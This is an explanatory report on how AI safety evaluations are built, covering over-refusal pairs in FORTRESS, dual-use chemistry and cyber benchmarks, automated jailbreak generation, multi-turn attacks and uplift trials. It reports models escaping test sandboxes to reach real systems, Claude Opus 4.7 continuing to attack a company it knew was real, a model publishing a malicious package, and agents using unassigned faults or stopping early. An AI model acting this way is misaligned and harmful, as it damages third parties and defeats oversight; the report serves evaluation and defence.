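A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything, including requests from students, doctors and security staff. FORTRESS tests for this by pairing each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, 500 of them public, with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. In one pair, the adversarial prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 Boston robbery, set in the present day, that explains how the thieves defeat modern security systems. The harmless prompt asks only for an account of the robbery, so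 a model that refuses every request about robbery will fail it.

Experienced red-teamers wrote the prompts in March and April 2025, after trying out tactics on several leading models. Practising on only one company's model would have produced prompts that happened to work on it, making that model look worse than its rivals. To make the comparison fairer, the red-teamers developed about a fifth of the prompts against models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth against models from other companies. Knight and colleagues present this as a best effort, because a company whose models were not used still has an advantage.

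For every adversarial prompt, experts also wrote a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. Three AI models apply it, and the majority decides each question. If a rubric has five questions and the majority answers yes to three, the reply scores 60. The average over all prompts is the model's risk score. A separate AI checker counts how many harmless prompts the model refuses. (How far to trust AI graders is a question for a later section.)

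The results below come from Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard, and cover models from 2024 and 2025. The first row is hypothetical.

| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.6 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 54.9 | 1.4% |
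| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Judged on risk alone, the useless model in the first row would rank best. The refusal rates in the second column also change how the real models compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the real models in the table, but it refused about one harmless prompt in five. OpenAI's o3 refused about a third as many, and its risk score was only three points higher, with overlapping margins of error. Llama 3.1 405B had a lower risk score than Claude Opus 4, but it refused more than twice as many harmless requests. Newer models do not always have lower risk scores. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 20.5 without extended reasoning, although the lowest score on the leaderboard has fallen to 8.2.

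The averages omit details a developer would want to know. A risk score of 20 could describe a model that gives complete help on one prompt in five, or one that gives a fifth of the dangerous content on every prompt. The complete answers would worry most people more. Only 30 of the 500 public prompts concern biology, so each one moves a biology score by more than three points. The dataset excludes offensive hacking, partly because its authors could not find an objective way to score it automatically. The paired prompts can also be easy to tell apart. In one chemistry pair, the adversarial prompt asks how to make a banned weapon and the harmless one asks how to make aspirin. A model could get both right and still mishandle the many real questions that fall between them.

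### Questions that could serve either purpose

DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, consists of 600 questions from that middle ground. Scale built it with CAISSI, the US government centre for AI standards and testing, which chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. A typical question describes a process that a chemist could use to make either a useful or a harmful material, and nothing in the question shows which the user intends.

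Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered.

Answering a dual-use question is not a failure in itself. Most people who ask about synthesis have ordinary reasons, and a model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that the models' willingness to answer did not depend on the risk and benefit they identified. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case. A developer that relies on its model to identify danger and act on it would therefore have to check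 both steps, because a model can identify a danger and still answer.

Sehwag also describes DualChem as a way to study how much help a novice could get. Accuracy on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of that, because a novice may not understand the correct answers or notice the wrong ones. At 67% accuracy, about one answer in three would be wrong.

Other groups have found similar problems with different designs. *CyberDualEval* (2026) has 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each with three phases (1,290 in total). The model first analyses the fault, then demonstrates that it is real, and finally writes an attack that uses it. Security staff need the analysis every day, but a finished attack is much closer to a weapon. The main score measures how much a reply reduces the work left for someone planning unauthorised use. *CyberDualEval* found that current models did not distinguish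 well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. For some tasks, the researchers also built working environments to check whether the model's answer was correct, as well as whether it gave one.

One part of *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a chemistry company, uses a range instead of pairs. It asks about the synthesis of many molecules, from harmless ones through controlled drugs to chemical weapons, and records where refusals begin. It also checks whether refusals depend on how the question represents the molecule. A model whose refusals changed with the notation would be responding more to how a molecule is written than to what it can do. In biology, *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests both whether a model identifies a risk in research work and whether it refuses.

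### How authors' choices decide which harms appear

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and found that dataset authors can decide quite informally which harms to include. Ten reused existing datasets, usually keeping their categories. One sampled mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought them the most important and straightforward, and gave less attention to fake news about celebrities. Another, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. These decisions are sensible for a small project, but someone who later downloads the data may assume the list of categories is complete.

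Fixing the categories in advance and leaving them open both have drawbacks. One team chose 22 categories before it began, which made its coverage systematic but could have led it to overlook anything unexpected. The practitioner with the chatbot forum read the conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. He could find things nobody had predicted, but another researcher might have sorted the same conversations differently.

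Few of the people making these choices had specialist knowledge of the harms. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields specifically on red teaming. One acknowledged that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for a poison gas are accurate. A dataset made without a professional's help can be used to test whether a model will answer, but not whether the answer is dangerous.

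Judgments of harm can also depend on place, and a model's answers can depend on language. One practitioner could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether long use of a mobile phone would damage his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic about his going blind, while the Chinese answer, which an English-only dataset would have missed, dismissed the worry and encouraged him to keep using the phone.

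Translating the prompts does not fully solve this, because a translated prompt may still describe an American situation. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates language from setting by comparing prompts in English and Korean, and prompts set in American and Korean contexts. If a model gives more harmful help with a Korean request about a Korean target, the comparison can show whether the language or the setting is responsible. The remedy depends on the cause, since more safety training in Korean would do little for a model that fails to recognise Korean institutions. *ROK-FORTRESS* contains 1,235 adversarial tasks and keeps the harmless counterparts from the original dataset.

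The most common limit was a focus on single prompts, which 19 of the 22 practitioners studied. The other three worked with conversations of several turns, where a user can hide the purpose of a request by spreading it over many messages. Single prompts are easier to write, score and compare, so the harms that are easiest to count get the most attention.

The interviews mainly cover academic work, since fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers also deliberately left out datasets about security exploits and code. Companies' private datasets may be better or worse, but outsiders have little chance to find out.

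### People and programs as authors

Having experts write prompts is slow and expensive. Knight and colleagues note that a human tester can spend hours finding a single vulnerability. At WMDP's minimum of $48 a question, a set the size of Anthropic's 2022 collection would cost about $1.9 million. Developers also need new items regularly, because published ones end up in training data. They therefore have a strong reason to have a program write the prompts.

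The simplest programs for writing prompts fill in templates, for example by combining a list of regulated substances with a list of standard requests. Others rewrite existing harmful prompts. Diao and colleagues found that the rewritten prompts stay close in meaning to the originals, so rewriting enlarges the dataset without adding much variety. The success rate of rewritten prompts can also depend heavily on the model. Prompts from one rewriting program succeeded about 87% of the time against a DeepSeek model and about 2% of the time against two Llama models.

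AutoRed starts without existing prompts. A language model with weak safety training writes harmful requests from the point of view of various invented people, which makes the requests more varied. The researchers test a first batch on six small models and score each request by how many of the models give a harmful reply. They then train another model to predict this score, so they don't have to run every new request on all six. Requests with low predicted scores are rewritten. Requests that scored six became a "hard" set of 820 prompts, and those that scored five became a "medium" set of 6,342.

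The prompts transferred well to larger models. On the hard set, the attack success rate was about 82% for GPT-4o and 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while none of the four human-written sets in the comparison reached 10% on any model. This gap is partly due to selection rather than automation. Diao and colleagues kept the prompts that their scoring model predicted would succeed against all six small models. The comparison sets had not gone through that filter, and they were older and public, so the developers of the tested models may have trained on them.

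The test also did not measure how dangerous the replies were. An AI grader sorted them into "safe" and "unsafe" without checking whether the content was correct or useful to an attacker. *SciHazard* criticises such graders for lacking scientific expertise and relying on superficial features of a text. The 82% rate therefore shows that GPT-4o's refusals were easy to get round, but not how many of the replies would have helped anybody carry out an attack.

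One side result fits DualChem's finding. GPT-4o identified about 90% of the medium set as risky, yet gave harmful replies to about 78% of it. Even if every prompt it missed got a harmful reply, it must have given harmful replies to at least 68% of the prompts despite identifying them as risky. Better recognition of harmful requests would therefore have prevented few of GPT-4o's harmful replies.

Records of real misuse are the most realistic source of test prompts. Tech Against Terrorism counted 30 cases in which AI had assisted terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths in total. One was a car bombing in New Delhi, which a plotter had used ChatGPT to research. Such records show what attackers ask, which may be duller and less elaborate than a red-teamer's prompt. Simple questions can still get usable answers, as Tech Against Terrorism found when it put almost 2,500 of them to 27 models and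 about a third of the replies contained usable content. But records cover only what people have already tried and somebody has noticed. None exist for a novel biological weapon, so developers have to rely on experts to imagine what an attacker might ask.

Combining human and automated work is probably best for most purposes. One interviewee used a language model to cover many risk categories and added prompts written by people for the rare and subtle cases. The FORTRESS team used AI models to help prepare its data, but people wrote every final prompt. Automation can supply quantity and variety once the threat model is settled. Experts are hardest to replace when choosing what to ask and writing the rubric, because a mistake there affects every score.

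### Keeping items private

Developers hold test items back to prevent contamination or to avoid helping attackers. If contamination is the only concern, they can publish the items when they retire the test, but a hazardous item has to stay private for as long as it would help an attacker. To guard against hazardous content, WMDP removed any question that an expert flagged, had two more experts check every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and got lawyers' help in checking the set against US export controls.

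A developer whose questions are more dangerous cannot publish any of them. The developer in the running example would probably keep them on machines that few employees can access, record who opens them, and run the test itself, so that outsiders receive only a score. It would have to guard the model's replies just as carefully, because a correct answer from a low-refusal model explains how to get past a difficult step that the question may only name.

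Researchers found the repetition in BeaverTails and the disputed labels in HarmBench because they could read the items. All of DualChem's data is held out, so only Scale and its partners could notice similar mistakes there. Max Fenkell of Scale defends this on the ground that models learn widely distributed tests, and that a government can trust a result only if the models have never seen the questions. That is a good reason to keep the data from models and the companies that train them, but it doesn't rule out a confidential review by a few independent chemists, on terms like those METR had with Anthropic.

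In 2024, Li and colleagues objected more broadly that developers kept their evaluations private, so other researchers could not use them to develop protections. The private tests also covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score gave no assurance about the rest. Researchers can still face obstacles when data is public. One interviewee said that OpenAI had banned his laboratory from its service for violating the terms of use, after a red-teaming study that necessarily produced harmful content.

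Publishing part of a dataset lets outsiders learn something about the rest. Anyone can run the 500 public FORTRESS prompts with their rubrics and compare the result with the leaderboard, which combines public and private prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.1 on the public prompts and 13.0 on the full set, and DeepSeek R1 scored 78.1 and 74.4 (lower is better). Neither model could have trained on the published dataset, so the public prompts seem to be slightly harder to resist than the private ones. If a later model did much better on the public prompts than on the full set, the most likely explanation would be that its developer had trained it on them.

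## How simulated tasks and conversations are built

A simulated task needs more than the wording and scoring method of a written test question, because the model acts over many steps and each action changes what it can do next. The designer has to build the setting, decide what the model may use and for how long, and find a reliable way to tell what the model achieved.

### The parts of a scenario

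The table breaks down the test from the running example, in which a model starts from one staff account in a replica of a small firm's network and tries to reach the file server. The details are illustrative. (A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, usually a word or part of one.)

| Part | In the replica network | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 40 machines with fixed software versions, and one ordinary staff account | Someone leaves an administrator's password on the first machine, and the task becomes trivial |
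| Goal | Read a secret code stored on the file server | With a vague goal such as "compromise the firm", two graders may disagree about success |
| Tools | A command line and standard security software | A tool doesn't work, and the model fails for that reason |
| Budget | 20 million tokens or eight hours | The model runs out while still making progress |
| Milestones | Map the network, gain a second account, reach a second machine, reach the server | Without them, a near miss looks the same as no progress |
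| Scoring rule | Full marks for the correct code, part marks for milestones | The grader believes a model that merely claims success |
| Stopping rule | The model submits the code, gives up or spends its budget, or a monitor detects traffic leaving the replica | A run continues after it has begun to affect real systems |

A model with software around it that lets it use tools over many steps is called an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Security tests check the outcome with the secret code (usually called a "flag"), which the agent can read only if the break-in worked.

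The guide also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to show that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct answer. Anthropic finds that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken. In one public benchmark, some tasks asked for a program without specifying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a zero caused by a broken task can look like evidence that the model lacks the capability.

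Agents can also do things that the scoring rule's designer never considered. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. A model that reached our file server by an unexpected route could also fail under a narrow scoring rule, so testers need to read transcripts as well as scores.

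### Why milestones give early warning

Suppose a simulated attack has nine milestones in a fixed order, and a model has the same independent chance of passing each one it reaches.

| Chance of passing each milestone | Average milestones reached | Chance of finishing | Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 70% | 2.2 | 4% | 34% |
| 90% | 5.5 | 39% | 99% |

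A developer that counts only finished attacks will probably record zero out of ten for both the 50% model and the 70% model. The milestones show that the 70% model gets more than twice as far as the 50% model. The next model, at 90%, finishes about four attempts in ten, which would surprise anyone who had seen only zeros.

Milestones are not equally hard in practice, so the average number passed can mislead. If a model passes six easy milestones and always stops at the seventh, the seventh may be the bottleneck that protects most firms. Testers therefore need to know where each attempt ends as well as the average.

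### "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. In the setup it describes, the 32 steps form nine milestones, and the agent has standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens.

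Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview the institute received averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are best treated as a minimum for what AI can now do on this test.

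Going from three finishes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the range for three successes. Better evidence comes from AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. No model had finished it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in three of ten attempts. A score therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, not to every checkpoint with the same product name, as AISI also points out.

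"Cooling Tower" also shows why testers should look at where a model stops. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so its failure is only weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Both networks are easier than many real targets. They have no staff defending them and lack security features that real networks often have. The agent starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still completing more steps as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so a better-funded attacker might get further.

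### ExploitGym

A test like "The Last Ones" covers a whole chain of steps but may give only ten observations per model. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead has 898 versions of one difficult step, turning a known software fault into a working attack. The faults come from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs code from web pages, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

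The agent receives the faulty software, a description of the fault and an input that triggers it. It normally has two hours and one attempt to retrieve a flag that it cannot reach by any permitted route. An AI judge then reads the transcript to check that the agent used the assigned fault and not an easier one.

Without this second check, the scores would have been much higher. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the assigned fault in only 157 cases. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the assigned fault in 120. In the other cases the agents found a different fault, sometimes after deciding that the assigned one was unusable. Wang and colleagues use the lower figures to compare models on the same problems. The higher figures matter at least as much for judging the risk of attacks, since an attacker can use any fault that works.

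GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, and none of the other four models solved more than 15. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The transcripts suggest that Opus 4.7 solved fewer because it often judged a fault unusable and stopped early, rather than because it was less skilled, and an attacker could tell it to continue.

When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks well after two hours. A two-hour test therefore understates the difference between the models.

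The main results also depend on conditions that favour the agent. The researchers had turned off standard protections in the target software, and turned them back on only to repeat the solved tasks. With the protections on, the number of working attacks fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. Still, 45 working attacks on protected software is a worrying number for a single model.

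The researchers had also arranged to test the models without the developers' filters. With OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. The researchers used their ordinary prompt for this check and didn't try to disguise the request, so the result shows that the filters detect a plain request for an attack, but not that they would stop someone trying to get round them.

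ExploitGym does not have a reference solution for every one of its 898 tasks, because working attacks are so hard to write. Some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, which makes the percentage of all tasks solved hard to interpret. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks in two hours, which is about two-thirds of the 239 that at least one model solved in any of the experiments.

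### AgentHarm

ExploitGym mainly measures skill, while the older *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) mainly measures whether an agent will refuse a plainly malicious job. *AgentHarm* has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Versions of these tasks with less detail or with a hint bring the total to 440.

In one task, the agent must find a seller of forged passports and order one by email. In the harmless version, it must find a consulate's website and report a lost passport. An agent that fails both probably lacks the skill, while one that fails only the harmful version is probably declining to help. Comparing the two also helps researchers tell whether an attack on the safeguards has made the model less competent, as some attacks do.

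All the tools are simulated. The search tool returns prepared results, and the email tool sends nothing. Grading is mostly done by ordinary code, which gives partial credit and checks facts such as whether the agent used the tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. An AI judge answers only narrow questions, such as whether the email asks for a passport.

In 2024, many leading models carried out a large number of these tasks even when testers made no attempt to bypass their safeguards. A simple attack designed for chatbots also worked on agents after minor changes, and the models could still complete several steps. These models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason to test agents separately, because a model that has learned to refuse a harmful question may not refuse a task with the same aim when it has tools.

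AgentHarm's public test set cost about $1 to $4 to run on GPT-4o, plus up to 50 cents for the AI judge. ExploitGym cost an estimated $34.55 per task with GPT-5.5, or about $31,000 to run all 898 tasks once. AgentHarm is cheap because it uses short tasks and imitation tools, which Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge make the tasks easier and less realistic. A high AgentHarm score shows that an agent will attempt harmful work, but not that it could complete a serious crime.

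### Conversations with a simulated user

AgentHarm's tasks state the malicious aim at the start, but a real user may reveal it gradually over a conversation. Testers could script such a conversation, but a later message may then respond to an answer the tested model never gave.

Many testers have a second AI model play the user. They tell it what sort of person it is playing, what that person wants and how many messages it may send. It writes an opening message, then responds to each of the tested model's replies. If the tested model refuses, the simulated user might give a reason for the request or ask for something smaller. If the tested model gives part of an answer, the simulated user can ask for the rest. A grader then reads the whole conversation.

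Anthropic recommended this method in a research post on 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, the post gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question can seem harmless on its own, and the intent to target vulnerable people becomes clear only from the whole conversation.

Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a conversation, because one harmful reply may be all the user needs. A model that responds well nine times and provides a scam script on the tenth would average 90%, even though the user now has the script. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

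This rule makes results depend on conversation length. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn will fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. Two developers can't compare their failure rates unless they use similar turn limits. Grading mistakes also accumulate, so a grader that wrongly objects to 1% of acceptable replies will fail almost 10% of ten-turn conversations that contain no bad replies.

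The model that simulates the user can also introduce errors. It may be less persistent than a real criminal, or its own safety training may keep it from fully playing the part. The tested model might then have a low failure rate only because the attacker was weak. Testers can check for this by having people play the user in some of the conversations.

In the post, Anthropic also recommends that developers define the behaviour they want to measure before they write a test, and that they involve both measurement specialists and experts in the harm. Developers should count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help, as FORTRESS does, because a model that refuses to talk about suicide fails a person who needs support. They should also state the statistical uncertainty in their results and check AI graders against human experts. Finally, they should document the set-up so that others can repeat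 it, because small choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change a result.

### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two kinds of test for the technology company Cisco, using 15 models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models.

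| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had rates of 12% to 16% in conversations.

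Amazon's Nova 2 Lite moved furthest up the ranking. Only three models did worse on single prompts, but none did better in conversations. It gave way to single prompts almost exactly as often as Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but in conversations Grok gave way 11 times as often as Nova. GPT-5.4 fell from close to the best on single prompts to tenth of the 15 models in conversations. A company choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite on single prompts alone would have picked Gemini, which gave way about nine times as often when the attacker could adapt.

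Some models did better in conversations, even though the attacker has more chances there, but the figures don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation. Conley and Chang chose the prompts partly because those prompts had worked well before, and they describe their study as comparative rather than causal. The change in a single model's rate could therefore reflect different content as well as the attacker's ability to adapt. The change in the ranking is more reliable because the ranking compares models on the same kinds of test.

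Conley and Chang also count differently from Anthropic, reporting the share of attacks within conversations that succeeded. An average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks, so the rates would probably be higher if one success were enough to fail the whole conversation. Each model faced about 466 attacks on average, which gives a rate near 12% a margin of error of about three percentage points. The order of the models clustered between 11% and 14% could therefore easily be due to chance.

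The study is only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. Its prompts cover profanity and hate speech as well as violence, and most categories received only about five conversational attacks per model. It also tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. Chang told Help Net Security that such filters reduce the risk but do not remove it (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*).

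Conley and Chang suggest a manual review whenever a model's two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. They also want developers to disclose how settings affect safety. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved its rate in conversations, so a rate published without the setting could be badly wrong for half the product's users.

### When tests reached real systems

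A simulated user can only write messages, but an agent with security tools can damage real computers if its environment is connected to them. This happened in 2026, when several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software fault and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

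Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's had not broken out of their test environments. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the environments, had left the connection open. In all three scenarios, the models had to find a flag on another machine, and Anthropic had set no limits on where they could look.

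The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of real data. In each of its four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

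Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This seems right about how the models got onto the internet, but less convincing about Opus 4.7's later behaviour, because by then the model had identified the company it had reached as real. The research model stopped, which is more encouraging, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

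Anthropic ran the tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Testing for maximum ability usually means removing such protections before anyone knows how capable the model is, so safety depends heavily on how well the test environment is isolated.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check its outside vendors more rigorously, and it encouraged other developers to review their own past runs. Ryan reports that by November, Anthropic had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and had added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed that access. Live monitoring can stop a run before damage spreads, while a review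 of past transcripts can find the damage only afterward. Mythos 5's package was available for about an hour, so a person watching the run would have had time to intervene.

Some remedies require much less work. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet at all if it had clearly told them which systems were part of the exercise. The starting state of any such scenario should include a list of permitted targets, and contact with any other system should trigger the stopping rule.

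### Realism, safety and repeatability

Developers want realistic tests because artificial ones can produce misleading results. An agent that succeeds in an undefended network may fail in one that is monitored for intruders, so AISI is adding active defences to its simulations. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test (discussed in a later section). According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has responded by basing some scenarios on real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure.

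A more lifelike simulation can be more dangerous if its containment fails. Test networks often contain realistic companies and documents, so a model can't infer from a realistic target that it has left the exercise. If a simulation is indistinguishable from the real world, developers need containment that works even when the model doesn't notice it has reached a real company.

Realism also makes tests harder to repeat. A public website can change between tests, and a model's score may change with it. In ExploitGym, the agent can reset its target to the same clean state, and anyone can rebuild the environment from a stored copy. AgentHarm's imitation search tool gives every model the same results for the same query. Simulated users are harder to control because they write something different each time. Testers can keep the simulated user's instructions and model fixed and run many conversations,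 but they can't give two models exactly the same conversation unless they use a script.

Testers sometimes give up accuracy to keep results comparable. AISI limits each task in its set of shorter security exercises to 2.5 million tokens, although it knows this understates what the newest models can do. The limit helps track progress over the years, but results obtained under it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

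For most tests of dangerous capabilities, the best compromise is probably a sealed replica that uses recorded web pages instead of the live internet. A developer can then reserve real connections for a few runs that people monitor in real time. A recording contains only the pages somebody saved, so a model that looks for a missing page may fail a task it could have completed on the real internet. Testers should check the transcripts for such searches before they accept a low score.

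## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Tests in a simulated network measure what a model can do when it operates the tools itself. A model's score is much less informative for threats that also require a person's physical work and judgement, such as a biological weapon. OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on a written test, but experts had written the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

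Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already had. To measure it, testers give one group of people the model, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how many in each group succeed.

### Difference and ratio

Suppose 2% of amateurs reach the file server in the replica network with an ordinary internet connection, and 8% do so when they also have the model. Testers can report the uplift in two ways:

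- Difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it = 8% − 2% = 6 percentage points
- Ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it = 8% ÷ 2% = 4

When amateur intruders' success rate rises from 2% to 8%, it is correct to say either that they are four times as likely to succeed or that their success rate rose by six percentage points. The first sounds alarming, while the second sounds modest because 92% of them still fail. The difference in percentage points gives the number of extra successes, which is 60 per 1,000 intruders. A rise from 50% to 56% would also produce 60 extra successes, but the ratio would be only 1.12.

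The ratio is often better for predicting results outside the trial, where attackers succeed less often because nobody supplies them with working equipment. If only 0.2% of amateurs succeed against real firms, a fourfold rise to 0.8% might be a plausible forecast, but a rise of six percentage points is not.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio as the main measure. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. That reading needs a large control group, because when none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

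### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative example, a trial of laboratory work that it describes as the largest of its kind.

The trial recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were therefore new to the laboratory work but probably better prepared than a random member of the public.

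A computer program randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with language models and 76 to a group without. If people had chosen their own group, the most enthusiastic might have picked the models, and the effect of their enthusiasm would have looked like uplift from the models.

The control group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous biology. The control group's internet access matters because almost any model would look dangerous if the control group had no internet.

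The *stand-in task* was five laboratory exercises that used harmless materials and together resembled producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could try each exercise as often as they liked.

It is hard to know how well uplift on a harmless task predicts uplift on a harmful one, because nobody can run the harmful task to check. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by features such as the expertise and tools they need, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their worked example, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would account for only about 6% of the variation.

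*Blind grading* means the assessors do not know which group produced a result. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before anyone tested them. The participants knew whether they had a model.

Finally, Hong and colleagues *registered one primary outcome before the trial began*, the share of people who completed the three core exercises (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). They did this because, with five exercises and many ways to measure progress, some comparison would probably favour the models by chance.

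The Frontier Model Forum warns that registering a plan in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover design flaws only during the study. Hong and colleagues found that they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original pass mark in virus production. They lowered the mark after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so they did not know which group the change would favour.

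### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core exercises (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

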